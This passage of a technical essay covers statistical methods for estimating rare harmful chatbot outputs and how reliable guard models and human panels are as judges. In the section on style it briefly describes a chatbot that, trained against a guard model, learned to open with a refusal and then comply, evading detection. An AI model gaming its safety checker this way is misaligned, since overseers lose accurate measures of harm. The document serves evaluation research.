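The guard model's flag rate looks more useful, because the formula from the first section, *g* = *s·r* + *f*·(1 − *r*), connects it to the residual harm *r*. Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*r* = (*g* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Here *g* is 1%. If the guard model's sensitivity *s* is 80%, the answer depends on its false-alarm rate *f* as follows.

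| False-alarm rate *f* | Estimated residual harm *r* | Harmful responses in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.63% | 629 |
| 0.9% | 0.13% | 126 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.1% | −0.13% | impossible |

A change of 0.1 percentage points in *f* is enough to reduce the estimated harm to zero. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.9% to within 0.1 points, people would have to check the guard model's verdicts on about 34,000 harmless responses. Even then, the estimate of *r* could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25%.

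When the flag rate is zero, the numerator is −*f*, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. For the ordering chatbot's gate, the formula gives an estimate of zero defects.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same difficulty in a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The test's false-alarm rate was estimated from 371 samples presumed to contain no antibodies, 3 of which had tested positive. The corrected estimate of prevalence was 0.85%, with an exact interval from 0 to 2.06%. Testing more volunteers could not have eliminated this uncertainty, because the false-alarm rate would have been just as uncertain. With 3,324 antibody-free samples, the interval narrowed to between 0.68% and 1.87%.

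Cai and colleagues suspect that most of the "false positives" among those reference samples came from people who had been infected. Similarly, if some of the "harmless" responses in a guard model's reference set are actually harmful, the estimated false-alarm rate will be too high and the corrected estimate of harm will be too low.

### What a clean sample rules out

The alternative is to have people read a random sample of the 100,000 responses. If a share *p* of the responses is harmful, a sample of *n* contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound after a clean sample:

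*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 approximates −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many labels it takes to rule out a given rate. The figures for a clean sample are from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the other two columns extend the calculation to samples that contain some harm.

| Rate to rule out | No harmful responses found | One found | Three found |
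|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | about 78,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 470,000 | about 780,000 |

The last row needs more responses than the developer has. If raters read all 100,000, their labels would show how many of those responses are harmful, apart from rater errors, but could not show that the chatbot's harm rate in future use is below 1 in 100,000.

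With 3,000 labels, the developer can show that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 only if none of the labeled responses is harmful. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of this is only 22%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 19,400 labels, which would allow for up to 12 harmful responses.

Safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur calculates that a chatbot with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful responses to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. But Kaur also argues that benchmarks still have value, since 299 harmless and roughly independent responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%.

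*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to also ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. For the audit, that means asking how much of the harm the raters recognize. If they catch 80% of it and find none in a sample of 3,000, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

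When people do find harm, the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives both a lower and an upper limit. For *k* harmful responses among *n*, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which a sample would contain *k* or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*)·*p*^*i*·(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.025, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* responses from *n*. The lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain *k* or more harmful responses only 2.5% of the time. Because this interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end, its upper limit for a sample with no harmful responses is about 3.7/*n*.

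Finding three harmful responses in 3,000 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 0.29%, and finding 30 in 30,000 gives one from 0.07% to 0.14%. When harm is rare, the interval's width relative to the estimated rate depends almost entirely on the number of harmful responses found. For Redwood's baseline, that number was two, the injuries it missed.

### Telling two low rates apart

Developers often want to know whether a change in training has made a chatbot safer, and that takes many more labels than bounding a single rate. The usual formula for the number of labels per version is:

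*n* = 7.85·[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 labels per version, a figure Kaur also reports. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000. Detecting that a low rate *p* has halved takes about 47/*p* labels per version. This is nearly sixteen times as many as it takes to rule out a rate as high as *p* when the sample contains no harmful items.

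Redwood's classifiers missed about 0.08% of injuries. To distinguish that rate from 0.04%, researchers would need about 59,000 real injuries for each classifier. At the 2.4% injury rate in Redwood's test set, finding that many would mean labelling about 2.4 million completions.

Testing both classifiers on the same cases can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the better classifier catches everything the worse one catches, so every disagreement is a case that only the better one caught, and about 20,000 injuries would be enough. This doesn't help a developer comparing two chatbots, because the chatbots write different responses and people have to label both sets.

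### Several responses to the same prompt

All these counts assume that the labelled responses are independent. Suppose instead that the 100,000 responses are answers to 10,000 prompts, ten for each, and that people read all ten answers to each of 300 prompts. If one answer to a prompt is harmful, the others are more likely to be harmful too, so the 3,000 labels carry less information than 3,000 labels on unrelated responses. The standard correction is the design effect:

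1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of responses read per prompt, and *ρ* measures how similar the verdicts on the same prompt are. *ρ* is 0 if those verdicts are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels.

For example, suppose all the harm comes from 1% of the prompts, and a tenth of the answers to those prompts are harmful. The overall rate is then 0.1% and *ρ* is about 0.1, so the design effect is 1.9 and the 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones. If the harm came instead from 0.1% of the prompts, and every answer to them were harmful, *ρ* would be 1. The 3,000 labels would then be equivalent to 300 independent ones, and finding no harm in them would only rule out rates of 1% or more.

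The developer can avoid most of the problem at no cost by taking one response from each of 3,000 prompts. But prompts can also be related, for instance when someone has written many of them from one template.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from 10 templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. On problems set aside for testing, using fewer templates increased the standard deviation 3.52-fold, while the formula above had predicted 2.77-fold. A fuller formula that also accounts for the limited supply of templates predicted 3.49-fold. The results concern accuracy, not rare harm, but they suggest that a developer with few distinct prompts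 should not rely on the simpler formula.

Clustering is especially hard to account for when the sample contains no harm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity between scores in the same group. But if every label is "harmless", the scores don't vary, and the standard error is zero however the responses are grouped. The exact interval assumes independent data, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, so it isn't a substitute. Kaur also warns against putting the reduced number of labels into the exact formula, and suggests a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between prompts. With no harm in the sample, the data contain almost no information about *ρ*, so the developer has to assume a value or take it from an earlier audit.

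Published results do not always allow even a rough correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The exact confidence interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were bad, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a bad response.

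### Dividing the labels between flagged and unflagged responses

A random sample of 3,300 responses would contain only about 33 that the guard model had flagged, so the developer would do better with stratified sampling, which DeepMind used. Suppose people label 300 flagged responses and 3,000 unflagged ones, and find 40 harmful responses among the flagged and 3 among the unflagged. The 40 harmful responses are 13.3% of the flagged ones, the same share that people confirmed as harmful in the audit of responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged.

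| Group | Responses | Labels | Harmful labels | Estimated harmful responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 40 | 133 | about 100 to 180 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 99 | about 20 to 290 |

The estimated total is 232 harmful responses, or 0.23%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the three harmful responses in the unflagged group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of a stratified estimate, which for large groups is approximately:

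variance = Σ *W*²·(1 − *n*/*N*)·*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The sum is over the groups, where *W* is a group's share of all responses, *N* is its size, *n* is its number of labels and *p* is its harm rate. In this audit, the standard error is about 16 responses for the flagged group and 56 for the unflagged group, so the unflagged group accounts for 92% of the total variance. People would have to read about 27,000 unflagged responses to make the unflagged estimate as precise as the flagged one.

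The combined estimate from the two groups has a standard error of 59 responses. A simple random sample would need about 6,300 labels to match that, so stratification nearly halves the number of labels needed. If people had found no harm in the 3,000 unflagged responses, the estimated total would have been 133, but the unflagged group could still have contained up to 99 more harmful responses.

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to *W*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This rule, called Neyman allocation, requires guessing the harm rate in each group before anyone has read the responses. The table divides 3,300 labels on the assumption that 13.3% of flagged responses are harmful.

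| Assumed harm among unflagged responses | Labels on flagged | Labels on unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 3,190 |
| 0.1% | 320 | 2,980 |
| 0.01% | 840 | 2,460 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 (all of them) | 2,300 |

The more a developer trusts the guard model, the fewer unflagged responses people read, and the harder misplaced trust is to detect. In the last row, if people read 2,300 unflagged responses and found no harm, the unflagged group could still contain about 129 harmful responses, although the developer assumed it contained one. Someone who mainly wants a safe upper limit should read more unflagged responses than Neyman allocation recommends.

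Choi and colleagues tested several allocations on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, dividing them equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and the ideal Neyman allocation, which used the true error rates, reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41. Proportional allocation works less well in the audit because it assigns only 33 labels to the flagged group. The standard error would be 79 responses, hardly better than the 82 from a simple random sample.

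### When raters raise false alarms

The estimates so far assume that the human labels are correct. If raters mistakenly label 1 in 1,000 harmless responses harmful, they will label an average of 3 of the 3,000 unflagged responses harmful even if none are. The example also had 3, so rater error could account for all 99 harmful responses estimated for the unflagged group.

A larger sample does not lower the raters' false-alarm rate, just as it does not lower a guard model's. If the same raters read all 99,000 unflagged responses, they would raise about 99 false alarms. To measure a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs raters whose false-alarm rate is well below 1 in 10,000. Redwood's double-labelled test set may have come close to that rate.

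This problem affects the flagged group much less. Its 260 harmless responses would produce about 0.25 false alarms on average, compared with 40 "harmful" labels.

A second rater can catch false alarms by labeling only the responses that the first rater called harmful. In the example, that takes only 43 extra labels. Cai and colleagues recommend the same for medical surveys, where an independent second test of the positive cases would remove almost all the false positives. If two raters independently raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000 responses each, both would do so on the same response only 1 time in a million.

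Raters' errors are probably not independent, because a response that wrongly looks harmful to one rater may look harmful to another for the same reason. If the second rater repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, the floor would fall from 99 responses to about 30. The second rater therefore needs some way to judge the case differently, such as more expertise or access to the facts.

Asking the same model to rate an item again adds little independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Across all the models and prompts tested, even unlimited repetition would have been equivalent to no more than about three independent ratings.

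Relabelling only the positives also loses real harm. If each rater catches 80% of harmful responses and their errors are independent, both will flag only 64% of them, and nobody rechecks those the first rater missed. In the ordering-chatbot study, two people independently read 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They agreed on 8, and 7 of their 8 disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If the person who found 9 had gone first and the other had checked only those, they would have confirmed 8 of at least 15 defective conversations.

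The developer can correct for harm the raters miss by measuring their sensitivity, for instance by mixing known harmful responses into the sample. The correction is accurate only to the extent that those responses resemble the unknown harmful ones, which have already got past the proxy and perhaps the guard model too.

### How many labels a model judge can save

A developer can also combine a small set of human labels with a model's verdicts on every response. One method, prediction-powered inference, takes the model's flag rate and adds the average of the human label minus the model's verdict on a random sample. This doesn't require separate estimates of the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

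*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that, in large samples, this method always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The most efficient method for a yes/no judge has an even smaller variance. It amounts to multiplying the harm rate that people find in each group, flagged and unflagged, by that group's share of all responses, then adding the results. The stratified audit already did this, so a more complex formula would gain little more from the guard model's verdicts.

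The Rogan–Gladen estimator can easily require more human labels than it saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to the exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only 6 of these pairs would have needed fewer human labels for estimating the judge's error rates than for directly checking a random sample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it with the estimator would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. On a second benchmark, with questions that included images, the estimator would not have saved labels for any of the 56 pairs.

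When harm is rare, correcting the guard model's flag rate takes even more labels relative to measuring the harm directly. If the audit's estimates of the model's sensitivity (57%) and false-alarm rate (0.87%) are correct, a developer would need about twelve times as many by Choi and colleagues' formula. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that the developer can find enough harmful and harmless examples without extra labelling.

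*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the data into groups. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the error is mostly random, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The method probably helps less when harm is rare, because a few harmful examples don't narrow the range for the judge's sensitivity much.

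No unbiased method can get far beyond this with an ordinary judge and random sampling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a yes/no judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most:

1/(1 − *ρ*²)

In this formula, *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They also proved that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Such a judge can save at most half the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. In safety evaluations, the model's success rate is its share of safe responses.

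The audit's final estimate is that 99.77% of responses are safe, so a program that labelled everything safe would agree with people that often. The guard model agrees with people less often, on 99.03% of responses, because it raises 867 false alarms and misses 99 harmful responses. The theorem therefore applies to it, as it would to almost any current guard model when harm is this rare.

Here, the theorem applies whenever the guard model's false alarms are at least as common as its correct flags. Its disagreements with people are its false alarms plus its misses, and the harmful responses are its correct flags plus its misses, so the misses cancel when the two are compared. When harm is rare, *ρ*² is roughly the share of flags that are correct multiplied by the sensitivity. In the audit, that is 13.3% × 57%, or about 0.08, so using the guard model's verdicts would save only 7% or 8% of the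 labels in a random sample.

Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were often well below one half. With yes/no verdicts on a general-knowledge test, the only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. If the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In the audit, such a judge could make at most 116 errors in 100,000 responses, but the guard model made 966.

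The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, so it doesn't apply to stratified sampling. The audit over-sampled flagged responses and saved nearly half the labels, whereas the same guard model would have saved less than a tenth with a random sample. If only 0.001% of unflagged responses were harmful, the best allocation could in theory reduce the number of labels about thirtyfold. But to confirm a rate that low, a developer would need a sample of about 300,000 unflagged responses with no harmful ones among them.

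## When a guard model or a human panel can serve as the gold standard

A few thousand human labels are affordable for a final check but not for every step of a training run, so most of the recent experiments used a model as the gold standard for at least part of the work. How good that model has to be depends on the finding. The table compares the main experiments, roughly from least to most demanding.

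| Experiment | Proxy and optimization | Gold standard | Human labels | Finding | What the gold standard had to get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Small reward models; best-of-N up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning | Larger reward model | None in the measurement | Gold score rose, then fell | Only consistency, since its scores defined the truth |
| Wachi and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 as filter; a reward model picked the best of up to 256 | HarmBench classifier | None | More draws returned more flagged responses with one reward model and fewer with another | Similar error rates on both reward models' selections |
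| Lee and colleagues | Jev's probability as training reward for 300 steps | Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss | 200 responses | Confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels | Similar error rates early and late in training |
| Welbl and colleagues | Perspective as training filter, BERT as output filter, steering | At least three raters per text | 300 texts per version | Most remaining high scores were false alarms | Correct verdicts on the flagged texts |
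| Angell and colleagues | No proxy; steering made harm common, and weights corrected for it | StrongREJECT judge | None | Single responses hid harm that appeared among 10,000 | A false-alarm rate far below the probabilities estimated |
| Ziegler and colleagues | DeBERTa as filter, up to 100 draws | Two labellers, and a third for disagreements | 100,033 completions | 2 or 3 misses among 2,447 injuries | Almost no false alarms among 73,000 passed completions |

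The 2022 reward-model experiment could use an imperfect gold model because it studied the gap between two models. Its researchers warned that such models are correlated with one another. A guard model would not have worked as the gold standard in Redwood's experiment, because its false alarms would have far outnumbered the few real misses.

### Accuracy on the outputs being judged

There is little evidence that choosing a larger guard model gives a researcher a gold standard better than the proxy. Across the 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the logarithm of model size was 0.21, which is not significant (p = 0.48). They describe the relationship as inverse, but the coefficient is slightly positive. With only 14 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so a fairly strong benefit from size is still possible.

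Those models also differ in their training data and their definitions of harm. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its two gpt-oss-safeguard models gives a cleaner comparison, because they differ mainly in size. It also gives results for gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model that served as the second gold standard in the Jev experiment.

| Test | Safeguard, 120B | Safeguard, 20B | gpt-oss-120b |
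|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | 82.9% | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| ToxicChat, real chatbot queries (F1) | 79.3% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Several policies at once (accuracy) | 46.3% | 43.6% | 32.5% |

The last test is strict because it counts a text as correct only if the model's verdicts match the reference labels under every policy supplied. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. The larger safeguard model has six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but this made little difference on any of the three tests. Training for the task helped the smaller safeguard model beat a general-purpose model of the larger size on all three. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than either safeguard model.

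A high overall score can also hide a weakness on the kind of prompt that matters for a study. A version of Qwen3Guard had the highest overall sensitivity in the 14-model benchmark, detecting 84% of all the unsafe prompts, but it detected only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. The next four models in the ranking detected all 154. Choosing a gold standard by overall sensitivity would therefore have meant picking the worst of the top five for that kind of request. The benchmark tested only prompts, so its results don't directly apply to chatbot outputs.

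Checking the judge on a handful of one's own examples is not much safer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for a task with code repositories. The researchers adjusted its instructions on 15 directories until it matched the human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it matched them only 51.9% of the time. If each directory counted once, those rates are 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. The exact 95% confidence interval for 12 of 15 extends down to 52%, so 15 directories would have been too few to rule out the worse result even if the instructions had not been tuned on them.

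The safest validation set is therefore a fresh sample of the outputs to be judged, taken after the optimization and not used to adjust the judge.

### Accuracy when harm is rare

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that make small, targeted changes to a model's parameters so that it stops answering harmful requests. They used Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 Flash as the safety classifier. Two people also labelled the responses of one chatbot, Qwen2-7B, and settled disagreements by discussion.

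The table gives the English results for one editing method on 100 requests. The last two columns follow from the other three and are not in the paper.

| | Unsafe by people | Unsafe by classifier | Agreement | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 88 | 84 | 96% | 4 | 0 |
| After editing | 3 | 7 | 96% | 0 | 4 |

The agreement rate is identical in the two rows, and the researchers cite agreement of 95% or more across all their settings as evidence that the evaluation is reliable. But the classifier slightly underestimated the harm before editing and reported more than twice the true amount afterwards. Four errors are a small fraction of 100 verdicts, but they outnumber the 3 unsafe responses.

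Four false alarms and no misses could be chance (p = 0.125). However, in all six edited versions that people checked, the classifier counted at least as many unsafe responses as they did, which fits the usual pattern of overcounting when harm is rare. In two other rows, the counts and the agreement rate can't both be exact for 100 responses, so the published figures may contain small errors.

The study also found that some edited chatbots answered by repeating one word over and over, a failure that harm classifiers aren't designed to detect. The classifier correctly labeled these responses safe, so a better gold standard for harm wouldn't reveal the problem. Dong and colleagues used a separate program to detect repetition. They chose Qwen2-7B for the human check because it had this problem least, so the check gives little evidence about the classifier's accuracy on the chatbots that the editing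 had damaged most.

### Which way the errors run

If a gold standard is wrong, it helps to know whether its figures are too high or too low. Two validation studies reached opposite conclusions about their judges.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for chatbots that accept speech, using a 7-billion-parameter judge model to identify harmful responses. People labelled 500 responses without knowing which chatbot had produced them, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided. The judge wrongly flagged 43 responses as harmful and missed 3 that were, so the researchers concluded that their harm rates were upper bounds.

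Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested chatbots in English and Hausa, a West African language, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two safety experts labelled 270 responses. Gemini missed 26 harmful responses and raised 10 false alarms, and the researchers concluded that the study's harm rates were lower bounds. They report a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is the 26 misses divided by all 270 responses, but the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

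| Check | Harmful by human label | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Overstates harm when the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 186 of 500 (37%) | 98% | 14% | 89% |
| Said and Sani | about 195 of 270 (72%) | 87% | 13% | about 50% |

The rates in this table are calculated from the published results, and the last column uses the formula for the reported rate *g*. The two judges raised false alarms at nearly the same rate. The Gemini judge understated harm mainly because most of the responses it judged were harmful, which left few chances for false alarms and many for misses. If its error rates stayed the same on a chatbot with a true harm rate of 1%, it would report about 14%, so its figures could not be treated as a lower bound.

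The judge's error rates would probably change on a different set of requests. Lin and colleagues report harm rates as low as 0.6% on one set, which would be impossible if the judge flagged 14% of harmless responses there. Validation on a mixed sample gives the direction of the error for that mixture, and a researcher has to check again before assuming the same direction for a much safer set of outputs.

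A judge may also rate responses from its own developer's models more leniently, which Said and Sani call kinship bias. On a subset of 150 responses, the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. The two judges gave identical rates for Claude 4.5 Opus. If the subset was split evenly among three chatbots, the difference comes from four responses, which is very weak evidence.

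### Style

In all 43 false alarms in the speech study, the chatbot refused and then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. The judge apparently reacted to the topic.

Guard models can make the opposite error on responses that look similar. When a chatbot trained against WildGuard learned to open with a refusal and then comply, Qwen3Guard passed most of the responses that gpt-oss flagged. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for this weakness and identifies a likely cause in the data used to train guard models. About half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training set are refusals, and none of those refusals is labeled harmful. A guard model can therefore do well in training by treating the wording of a refusal as proof that the response is safe.

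The researchers tested this by adding refusal wording to harmful responses without changing the rest of the text. WildGuard was the most affected of the nine guard models. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also changed some verdicts, but their training data is not public, so the cause can only be inferred. For two guard models trained on a wider variety of safe responses, refusals had barely more effect than irrelevant sentences. Smaller versions of a model were generally more vulnerable than larger ones, so size may help here even if it does little for overall accuracy.

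This weakness can be at least partly repaired. In the main test, the refusal wording initially caused seven guard models to miss an average of 16.4% of harmful responses. After Feng and colleagues switched off a small set of internal components linked to the error, the average fell to 3.4%, and accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed.

General-purpose judges have similar problems. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 such models which of two responses was safer, with a tie allowed. In one test, the two responses were the same except that one began with an apology, so the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference (wins minus losses) of about 97%. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without the apology.

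The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared different responses from two chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing only the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29 points. These judges date from 2024 and compared responses rather than labelling them one at a time, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current guard models.

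Judges that agreed better with people were not reliably more resistant to style, and neither were larger judges. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree well with human labels. It will fail only when apologies and safety no longer occur together, as can happen after training. Combining several judges improved both agreement and resistance but did not remove the sensitivity to style.

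Some judges are less easily influenced. Jev's verdict rarely changed when Lee and colleagues added opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to harmful responses. But a style-sensitive gold standard is particularly risky in a training experiment because training changes style. If a chatbot starts to apologize more, the gold standard's error rates change during the run, and even the measured trend may be wrong. A researcher can easily test for this by rewording a sample of responses without changing what they tell the user, then counting how many verdicts change.

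### The same definition of harm

Disagreement between a proxy and a gold standard counts as an error only if both are meant to measure the same thing. Qwen3Guard's results, for example, depend heavily on whether its "controversial" label counts as unsafe. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, counting it as unsafe nearly doubled the model's sensitivity for the same outputs, but the published precision figures imply that it also raised the false-alarm rate from about 7% to 46%. Most of the benchmark's labels came from Perspective scores, so the comparison can't show which definition of unsafe is closer to human judgment.

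The speech study had a milder version of this problem. Its judge was trained to assess whether a response fulfilled the request, while the human raters assessed whether it was safe. Some of their disagreements may therefore reflect these different criteria.

Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard make it easier to align the definitions, because researchers can give the model the same written policy that the proxy's developers used. The reference labels also have to match that policy. For example, when OpenAI reused its 2022 moderation set, it had to adapt one policy to account for later changes.

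However, an experiment that uses one definition throughout will miss any harm the definition excludes. In DeepMind's study, for example, even a perfect gold standard would not have flagged false medical information. A researcher who suspects that the proxy's definition is too narrow can have the same responses labelled under a wider one, but should report the two results separately. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether disagreements come from the proxy's errors or from its narrower definition.

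### What a human panel adds

People can recognize harm that no classifier has been trained to detect, and they can explain their verdicts to one another. They are also less likely than a second guard model to share the proxy's training data and shortcuts. But a human panel has error rates, like any other gold standard, and its members often disagree.

The two experts in the Hausa study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, which researchers usually call substantial. The two raters in the Jev audit reached only 0.21, even though they shared written guidelines. Part of that difference may have nothing to do with the raters' skill, because kappa falls when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful responses, raise false alarms on 10% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of responses whatever the harm rate, but their kappa is 0.64 if half of the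 responses are harmful and 0.25 if 5% are.

Careful raters can therefore still have a low kappa in a study of rare harm. But a low kappa does mean that their disagreements make up a large part of the result, so the rule for combining their labels matters a lot. In the Jev audit, counting a response as harmful if either rater labeled it harmful would have multiplied the harmful share of the flagged responses by 2.5.

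The table compares three rules for a panel of three raters. Each rater has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the raters' errors are independent, and 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful.

| Rule for calling a response harmful | Harmful responses found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 80 | 999 | 1.08% |
| Any of the three | 99 | 2,967 | 3.07% |
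| At least two of the three | 90 | 30 | 0.12% |
| All three | 51 | 0 | 0.05% |

The majority rule is clearly the best of these for estimating a rate. It finds more harm than a single rater and nearly eliminates false alarms. The any-rater rule would overstate the rate about thirtyfold, but it misses almost nothing, so it's useful for collecting dangerous examples for someone more qualified to check.

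The majority rule looks this good only because the raters' errors are independent. If one harmless response in a thousand looked harmful to every rater, the majority rule would add about 100 false alarms, and the reported rate would roughly double. Adding raters of the same kind would not remove those false alarms.

Adding raters also doesn't help when none of them has the necessary knowledge. A rater without chemistry training may be unable to tell a working synthesis from a plausible but useless one, and three such raters would probably make the same mistake. HarmBench partly avoids this problem by also counting failed attempts to fulfil a request as harmful, which makes the labels easier to apply but changes what they measure. Raters may also lack local knowledge. Said and Sani wrote their requests around fraud and violence specific to Nigeria, which a rater from elsewhere might not recognize.

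None of the experiments in the first table compared labels from experts and non-experts on the same responses, so the size of this problem is unknown. It is probably small for insults and injuries in stories but could easily be serious for weapons or medical advice.

### The case for and against a model

A model is far cheaper than a panel. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to have a new version of Jev rescore 4,324 test items, and the judge calls for a whole training run cost about $2. At these prices, researchers can score every response at every step instead of a few hundred at the end.

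Models are also often right about which of two systems is more harmful. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how harmful the answers were. The same model had supplied some of the training rewards, so the trained models might have learned to produce answers that suited its particular judgments. The researchers also had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a different company, judge the answers to 300 requests. The two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.88 and gave the same result for every comparison between trained models. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, though both could share an error that people would notice.

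In the detoxification study, the classifier flagged 7 unsafe responses after one editing method and 31 after another, while people flagged 3 and 29. Both counts put the methods in the same order, but the second method left about four times as many unsafe responses as the first by the classifier's count and nearly ten times as many by the human count.

The main argument against using a guard model as the gold standard is that it can rank systems correctly by how harmful they are and still misestimate how often they produce harm. When harm is rare, that rate is often what a developer needs to know. Agreement between two dissimilar guard models can reasonably support a claim that one training method is safer than another, but a claim that fewer than one response in a thousand is harmful also requires people to check both flagged and unflagged responses.

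Model verdicts are also less repeatable than they seem. Three of the 11 judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested changed 3% to 6% of their verdicts when asked the same questions again, although a model with fixed weights and settings should give nearly the same verdict each time. Commercial models also change between versions. Two versions of Jev agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of test items, depending on the dataset. If a gold standard changed even 0.7% of its verdicts between two measurements, and 0.1% of responses were harmful, the changed verdicts would outnumber the harmful responses seven to one.

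### Positive controls

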